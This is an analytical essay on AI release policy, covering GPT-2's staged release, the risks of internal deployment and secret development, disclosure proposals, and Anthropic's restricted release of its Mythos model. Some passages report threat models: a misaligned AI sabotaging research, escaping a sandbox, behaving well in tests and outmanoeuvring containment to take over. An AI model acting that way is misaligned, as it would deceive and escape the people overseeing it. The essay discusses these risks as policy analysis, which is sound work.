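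In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits. Outside partners studied the model during these intervals. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

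By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. None had published a full-size model, and some had also adopted staged release. By November larger models were available, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that the company could not know of every threat.

The nine-month delay probably prevented little harm. People could have misused the smaller versions, or built their own, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced". Still, the delay produced information with little downside. The other groups' restraint also shows that a company can sometimes gain more time than its technical lead alone would give it.

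In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI draws a broader lesson. It says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden jump, and that it treated GPT-2 with outsized caution as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily better systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Under this policy, called iterative deployment, a company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, improves its safeguards and then releases a better model. Experience gives the policy some support. Laboratory tests tend to miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and after about two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

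Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped plan the GPT-2 release, rejects this history. He says that the release already was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that nobody based it on an expected jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He fears that the new account makes caution look foolish and would require companies to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. On that view, a long delay is itself harmful because the next model differs more from the last one, which makes past experience a poorer guide to it.

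GPT-2 is also weak evidence about far more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when capabilities grow exponentially, people who wait for visible harm will always respond too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, goes further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if a system has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should not build it until they know how to build it safely.

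OpenAI accepts that its policy of iterative deployment has limits. It says it may confine a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the model developed rather than the model itself, and Altman can imagine periods when the company has to trade some of its users' empowerment for society's resilience. The policy is best understood as a presumption in favour of release, which gives way when a mistake would do too much harm for learning from it to be acceptable. GPT-2 was nowhere near that point, so its history cannot show where the point lies.

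### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by an AI evaluation organisation in January 2025, argues that an AI model, unlike a car, can be dangerous before customers use it. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and employees can misuse the model. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might also sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Testing just before release comes too late to address these risks, though METR still wants such tests as a protection against misuse by customers.

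Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training that year after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* turns this concern into an argument against delaying release. Its author is worried about an AI that seizes power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people, and describes a simplified path to that outcome:

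1. A company uses an AI internally. The AI can do AI research by itself, and the public does not have it.
2. The AI helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does.
4. Otherwise the company uses the successor internally, and the process starts again.

On this account, the successor's goals depend on the goals of the AI that built it. If that AI was misaligned, or loyal to a small group, the company made the decisive mistake when it let the AI take over the research. A safety check at release, when the disaster happens, would come after that mistake.

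The author thinks the company would be very unlikely to succeed if it tried to withhold the dangerous successor. A system able to take over the world could probably behave well in tests and outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. It might escape, or someone might steal it. It would also be so useful that competitors and governments would push for its release.

Delaying only the public release therefore leaves the dangerous stage unchanged. It also widens the gap between internal and public models, because the company's staff go on working with the new model while the public uses the old one. Voters and officials judge AI by a model that is months out of date, and have less time to react when they learn what newer models can do. The few people with the best model gain power over everyone else. Independent safety researchers have to study weaker systems than the ones that matter. Early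 access for chosen partners would help somewhat, but the author thinks it misses most of the benefits of public release, because wide use shows what a model can do and makes the public aware of it.

The author concedes that delaying release probably helps prevent misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over the medium term (perhaps one to five years for AI), and is likely bad after that. The best strategy against misuse might even be to keep public models well behind the most capable ones so that defenders always have the advantage, although this would be expensive and require discipline. The author also concedes that accelerating research is a substantial downside of release, and only guesses that the benefits are larger. Finally, the author grants that delaying release may make a company or government more willing to delay internal use as well.

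The tentative conclusion is that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the proposal is to reverse the usual order, so that companies release a model to the public before using it in their own research.

The takeover argument assumes that an AI will do most of the research with little human direction, and that its goals will shape its successor's. Critics can reasonably doubt both assumptions. If people still direct the work and can inspect the result, a check before release could catch a bad model in time. Even if both assumptions are wrong, the arguments about hidden progress and concentrated power apply whenever a company keeps using a much better model than the public has.

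Developers can slow development as well as release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a higher level of danger called Critical, whether or not the company planned to release it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

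These measures put the checks where the AI Futures post proposes. A company acting alone will find them hard to keep up because its rivals can use the time to catch up. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, though agreement may be difficult to reach.

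### Secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), fifteen months before the post on delay. He guessed that frontier capabilities were typically announced to the public three to nine months after they first appeared. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

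A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the world's most powerful AI was trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely get it wrong. If they got it right, they would hold unprecedented power, and even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He now believes that they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that foreign governments will learn of progress regardless of what the public is told. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

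*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains why internal use of models could grow at the expense of release. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers, so if a model can do their work, the company may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it. Selling it would also help competitors. The company may also use the model with weaker safeguards than customers get, since safeguards often reduce what a model can do. With a large enough lead, it could accumulate economic and political power without outsiders noticing.

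Stix and colleagues admit that they found little public evidence that companies already do this. Their best example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. One case doesn't establish a trend, and the effects of a six-month delay could vary greatly depending on how fast the company's internal models improve in the meantime.

A commenter on a cross-posted copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects that whoever sets the goals of a superhuman AI holds the power, and that publicity does not change who that is. If the developers tell the government, the government may take their place. This also counts against release, because a subscriber to a model has no say in how the company trains the next one. Still, people need to know what is happening before they can demand a law or a say.

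### Disclosing what companies use internally

A company can reduce secrecy without giving attackers the model. The proposals differ mainly in who would learn what.

| Proposal | What the company would disclose | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Its best internal test scores and its case that the models are safe | The public, while at least 10,000 outside researchers could test the models under monitoring |
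| METR | Its policies on building larger models and on handling dangers before release | The public, with independent experts to examine the measures |
| Stix and colleagues | Capabilities, test results and safety measures, before internal use begins | Approved staff and relevant government agencies |
| Charnock and colleagues | How capable the models are, and how it uses, protects and governs them | The public in summary, regulators and trusted third parties in detail |

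Kokotajlo's proposal does the most to counter concentrated power, but it also carries the most risk, since any of the 10,000 researchers might misuse the model or leak what they learned. Stix and colleagues' version is safer, but the public would know no more than before, and the few who were informed would include the government, even if it wanted the power for itself.

Disclosure might also speed up the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel forced to make the same shift. Charnock and colleagues would therefore keep the exact figures private. This precaution would do little good if rivals are already racing as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo believes.

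There is some evidence that outside scrutiny finds real problems. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He discovered several new weaknesses, and his work did not require the public to have access to the model.

Disclosure is therefore a good answer to the complaint that delay hides progress. But it does not help a hospital repair its software or stop a company from using its best model to pull further ahead.

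### Working out the value of a delay

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Suppose that a company finishes a model and could release it at once, but waits for *D* months. Four quantities matter:

- *h* is the harm that each month of withholding prevents, until others match the model.
- *T* is the number of months until others match it.
- *b* is the benefit that the public loses in each month of delay.
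- *g* is the monthly cost of the internal-public gap, including hidden progress and concentrated power.

Withholding prevents harm only until month *T*, because after that attackers can use someone else's model. The lost benefits and the cost of the gap continue for the whole delay. So:

**Net value = *h* × min(*D*, *T*) − (*b* + *g*) × *D***

Here min(*D*, *T*) is the smaller of *D* and *T*. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. In each row, *b* is 3, *g* is 2 and *T* is 6.

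| Harm prevented per month (*h*) | Delay in months (*D*) | Total harm prevented | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 12 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 30 | −6 |

With *h* at 10, each of the first six months of delay prevents 10 units of harm and loses 5, so waiting is worthwhile. From the seventh month on, the delay loses 5 a month and prevents no harm, and by the end of the year these losses have cancelled the earlier gain. With *h* at 4, every month of delay loses more than it saves, so the company should release the model immediately. Under these simple assumptions, the best delay is always either *T* months or none.

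The gap cost can determine whether a delay does more good than harm. If the company also stopped using the model internally, so that *g* fell to zero, the six-month delay in the last row would prevent 24 units of harm at a cost of 18, for a net value of 6 instead of −6. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* advises delaying release only when development and internal use slow down too. A real pause would also have drawbacks, such as lost safety research and ground lost to a less careful rival.

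*T* is hard to estimate. The lag that Epoch AI found for open models in hacking is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the time before a closed model's release. If rivals learn by copying a model's answers after its release, withholding the model slows them down and makes *T* longer. A rival's model would probably end the protection if it had open weights and no working safeguards, but might not if its safeguards were strong.

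The formula also leaves out the value of repairs that outlast the delay. If hospitals fix their software during the six months, the fixes keep protecting them after attackers catch up. If these repairs prevent one further unit of harm a month for the next ten months, the net value in the last row rises from −6 to 4. This only happens if the hospitals, or the firms that write their software, can use the model while everyone else waits.

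Some harms are permanent, which a monthly average of harm doesn't show. A company can release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back published weights, and nobody can reverse an epidemic. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But withholding could also cause permanent harm if a small group or a misaligned AI used the delay to gain power that it never gave up. People will therefore see the same uncertainty as a reason for delay or for openness, depending on whether they fear an engineered disease or a takeover more.

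Adding up the benefits and harms of a delay also ignores who gains and who loses. A delay might spare a few hospitals a disaster but make a million small businesses each lose an hour of work a week. Someone who thinks the hospitals have a stronger claim will not accept that the total settles whether to delay. Outsiders also cannot easily check the company's figures.

Finally, the formula only covers full release or none. If a company gives the model early to hospitals, banks and the people who maintain widely used software, *b* falls and lasting repairs become possible, while most attackers still have to wait. The gap between the company and the general public remains, and the company also decides who gets early access.

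## Restricted access: the case of Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By December, anyone could buy a successor with safeguards. Security professionals could apply under published rules for a version with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic still decided which applicants got it.

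### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), argues that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

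Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted defenders to repair important software before that happened. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

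### How well the model could hack

Almost all the early evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in its model looking impressive. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

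The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), separates two abilities that Anthropic had described together, finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to crash a program or take control of it, and a successful attack needs both abilities.

The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had judged the two models equally good from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

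The model's advantage in finding flaws was harder to measure. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

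This evidence supports keeping the model from attackers, since its clearest advance was in writing exploits. It also suggests that the defenders Anthropic left out lost less than they feared, because they could already buy models that were good at finding flaws. But they still went without a model that could prove a suspected flaw was real by writing a working exploit, which saves time for the few people able to fix it.

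### Who got in, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The $100 million in credits covered substantial use during the preview, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it returned. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that help secure open-source software, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

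On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

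In the same post, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. General release would have to wait for highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the general public. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, as were their 5.2 successors. Separate AI systems checked each request to Fable. If a request seemed to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round the safeguards,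 and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic said on 2 June that it lacked adequate safeguards and on 9 June that it had them, which is easier to reconcile if it changed what it required. The first statement called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched were strong but imprecise, and sent even most harmless biology questions to the older model. Most customers gained a great deal from this compromise, but many biologists and security workers gained little.

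Customers of either version paid $10 for every million tokens they sent and $50 for every million they received, so restricted access cost no more than general release. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the version current in December. A scan with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost $375 on Mythos Preview and $120 on Mythos 5.2.

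The pairing continued after a US government order in June suspended both models for some weeks. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

Anthropic also shares what Mythos can do without giving people the model. Since August, large business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their own code. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. The service may be nearly as useful as the model to a hospital that only wants its software repaired.

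### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI took a different approach. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. People who proved their identity met fewer refusals when using existing models for security work. Those willing to undergo further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises clear, objective criteria and says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

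In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which ordinary customers already had.

OpenAI therefore restricted who could use an ability, while Anthropic in April restricted the whole model. A novelist or an accountant lost nothing under OpenAI's system but could not use Mythos Preview at all. Since June, Anthropic has used much the same system as OpenAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because its model was better at writing exploits and so more dangerous if its safeguards failed.

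OpenAI was more selective in biology. In April it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life sciences research, for approved business customers in the United States. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure setting. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from 11 September, and published prices took effect on 5 October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Research groups outside the United States therefore had to wait five months, regardless of how safely they worked.

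### Europe's wait

European officials began asking for Mythos within two weeks of its announcement. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions." Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, said European banks needed the model to protect themselves. Only some American banks had it then, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

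In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the hearing that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's side of the talks, had written to the Commission to offer the company's latest model.

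Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed around the end of May to let ENISA join Glasswing. The American suspension followed, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By comparison, it received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

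Anthropic was responsible for only part of this delay, and a model already on the market is easier to hand over. But ENISA lost most of the benefit of early access because of the wait. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. ENISA was already testing a rival's model by the time it could test Mythos.

### One company as maker, regulator and appeals court

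Anthropic built the model and decided who could use it, and anyone who objected could complain only to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security firm without the model might lose customers to one that had it, so Anthropic's choices affected competition as well as safety. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks asking a private American laboratory to let it see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure.

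Anthropic also had commercial interests at stake. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners, and all three offer Anthropic's models to customers through their cloud services. Axios observed that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. These facts don't show that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

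In Anthropic's defence, no public body was ready to make the choice. The Commission could not enforce its AI rules until August, and some officials in its AI Office thought the office was understaffed. Releasing the model to everyone, or to no one, would also have been a decision by one company. Anthropic discussed the model with American officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. These are good reasons for Anthropic to have decided in April, but they do not justify leaving the decision with it permanently.

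### Large companies first

Most of the named launch partners were among the world's richest companies and could already afford good security, so they needed help less than a small hospital did.

The reply is that people who maintain widely used software protect everyone who relies on it. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same web browser. If each had Mythos, they could all find the same flaw, but none could repair the browser for the others. If the browser's maker finds the flaw, it can send the repair to every hospital. Giving the model to that one company does more for the hospitals than giving it to all 10,000, and gives far fewer people access to it.

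This is a good argument for admitting Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. It is weaker for JPMorganChase, since a repair to a bank's private systems mainly protects that bank and its customers. Anthropic could answer that the failure of so large a bank would hurt many other people. The same is true of the largest European banks, so Nagel's complaint about competition has some force. The argument also depends on hospitals installing the repairs, because an attacker can still use a flaw on a machine that nobody has updated.

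Volunteers maintain much of the most widely used software and often lack the time to deal with many reported flaws at once. Anthropic donated $4 million, far less than its $100 million in credits. If organisations used the model in proportion to their size, most of those credits went to ones with their own staff. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits pay for the model to find and repair flaws, but a maintainer still has to read each proposed repair and decide whether to accept it.

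### Altman and "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Some academics had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity in the same way when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

A warning can be both true and good advertising. Epoch AI's review shows that the advance in writing exploits was real, though Anthropic's claims about finding flaws were harder to confirm. Willison, an independent software developer with no access to the model, found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Altman's company competes with Anthropic and was also offering a cybersecurity model only to approved users.

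His criticism is more useful as a warning about incentives. If declaring a model too dangerous to sell brings publicity and attracts large customers, a company may be tempted to exaggerate the danger. Independent tests before the announcement would make exaggeration harder.

### Independent researchers

Glasswing's selection rule excluded most professional AI researchers. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. A university group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI has no such software, so it would not have qualified even with better physical security and background checks.

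Researchers need access for two purposes. Some want to use a strong model to do their work faster, and Fable is enough for them unless its safeguards keep blocking their work. Others want to study the model itself, for example to learn whether it would help with an attack if its safeguards failed. They need a version with the safeguards removed, and sometimes the ability to retrain it.

Anthropic could reply that every additional user increases the risk of a leak and that AISI's tests had already provided an independent check, but a single government institute has limited time and its own priorities. In June, Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for further expanding access. Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for fewer restrictions on security work, but approval does not affect the biology safeguards.

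### What fair restriction would need

People who are refused access can reasonably ask to see the criteria, learn why they were refused, and appeal. They can also ask that someone outside the company have a say in the decision, and that the restriction end when the reason for it does. The table compares Glasswing at its launch with the rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which replaced it in October.

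| Requirement | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Only a general description of the partners | Detailed requirements for most applicants |
| Reasons for refusal | No commitment | No commitment |
| Appeal | No procedure | Applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days |
| Outside decision-maker | Discussions with US officials | The US government helps to review the highest tier |
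| End date | None, pending better safeguards | None |

The greatest progress has been on criteria. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers everyday protective work and is open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic aims to answer these applications in two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and has no target response time. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can supply evidence such as a client's reference. A freelance tester working alone cannot qualify for this tier, regardless of skill.

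An applicant who does not know why she failed can only guess what to change before she reapplies. A company may fear that detailed explanations would teach criminals how to pass, but it could still tell an honest applicant that it could not confirm her identity, or that her work did not require the tier she requested.

An appeal has to be quick, and it has to go to someone other than whoever made the original decision. If rivals will catch up in six months, an appeal that takes four months is nearly useless. The same standards should apply when a company revokes access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Immediate suspension makes sense when someone may be planning an attack, but a security firm that has done nothing wrong needs a way to get its access back.

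Involving the American government provides an outside check, but not one that is neutral toward a French electricity company. A panel that included foreign regulators would be fairer but slower, and its members might leak what they learned.

A fixed end date could arrive before the safeguards were ready. A better rule would end the restriction on a set date unless the company persuaded an outside body to extend it. A rival's release of an equally capable model could bring that date forward.

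### What other rules would have changed in April

Governments could take these decisions away from developers. An outside body would write the criteria, and a regulator answerable to elected politicians would apply them. National testing institutes would have a right to examine the strongest models and could ask the regulator to delay public release until defences caught up.

In April, such a right would have made little difference to AISI, which tested Mythos Preview without it. A European equivalent could have saved ENISA months of negotiation, provided Washington did not block it. Agreeing on whom to protect would have been much harder. The standard of "credible defenders" is less neutral than it sounds, because an American official might think first of companies that serve Americans, while a Kenyan citizen might think first of her own government's security agency. If the aim were to protect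 democracies, somebody would have to decide which governments counted, including whether to count those that were becoming less democratic. Elected governments have a better claim than Anthropic to make such choices, but they might have taken months to agree while the software stayed unrepaired.

A narrower reform would give outside safety researchers the same models as a company's own staff, at about the same time. In April this would have added perhaps a few dozen groups to the list. It would not have made hospitals safer in the short run, but it would have given the public better evidence. Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because Glasswing had raised spending at the same time. A researcher with access could have run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget and compared the results. That experiment would have tested Altman's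 accusation and shown excluded companies how much they were missing.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting all AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems, which are for learning. Users would have to register for stronger systems, which are for research and development, and the checks would increase with capability. The most capable systems would go only to vetted organisations, which would have to identify themselves and let the provider record their use. An assessor would look at a system's capability, how independently it acts, the damage it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The assessor would then place the system in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated.

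Under Toh and Jain's proposal, Mythos Preview would surely have landed in the top tier, so its users in April might have been much the same, but regulators or an independent body, rather than Anthropic, would have chosen them. The proposal would also require access for auditors and for people who test systems by attacking them, which would have helped some of the researchers Glasswing left out.

Their scheme might have made a bigger difference in June. Fable 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, and Toh and Jain say that a system's declared purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability. Applied strictly, this rule would have kept Fable 5 off general release, and millions of people with no interest in hacking would have gone without it. A regulator could avoid that result by assessing the model together with its safeguards, but would then have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be. Anthropic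 made that judgement for itself between 2 and 9 June.

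## What the companies' mission statements promise

Even Robert Nozick would have held a company to its agreements. If Anthropic or OpenAI has promised the public access to its models, people can claim that access without first settling what they are owed on grounds of need, contribution or power. Both companies have said publicly whom their work is for, but what they offer, and to whom, varies considerably from one statement to another.

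### OpenAI's statements from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) set out to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. The version on the company's website today also says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." The copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), published the same day as the announcement, instead ends with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. With "safely" included, OpenAI can withhold a dangerous system without departing from what its founders wrote.

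OpenAI had no product in 2015, and it offered to share its research. It said it would strongly encourage its staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote about distributing the benefits of AI, not AI itself. The company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this, so it could succeed without releasing anything. The Charter also defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so OpenAI could argue that the mission does not yet cover the models it sells. OpenAI also warned in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and the following year it withheld the full version of GPT-2.

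The Charter's best-known sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages something on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. This is OpenAI's strongest statement of loyalty, but it only weakly supports a public claim to access its models. A trustee should withhold a child's inheritance if handing it over would harm the child. A fiduciary for humanity would likewise have to withhold a model if releasing it would do more harm than good, and OpenAI would decide when that was the case.

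The promise of access returned in April 2026, when Altman wrote that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes, not just AI companies, should settle the key decisions about it. He did not say what those processes would be. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais pointed out that Altman had left out OpenAI's pledge, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead.

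Two more statements followed in June. OpenAI (2026) described itself in its public policy agenda as "committed to making our technology freely and safely accessible" and gave free ChatGPT as an example. Five days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI "should be available to everyone to use as much as they need". They said one of the company's three main goals was to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

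None of these statements mentions the newest or strongest model. OpenAI could make AI available to everyone by offering an old model for free. Another of the three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki believe that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The company could keep the automated researcher for itself, give the public a weaker system, and still say that AI was available to everyone. That would be harder to reconcile with another line in the same post, which says that a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability" would not be a good one.

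### Anthropic's purpose clause

Willison (2026) published the public benefit clause of Anthropic's charter from documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's purpose was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Every later version up to 2024 replaces that ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity."

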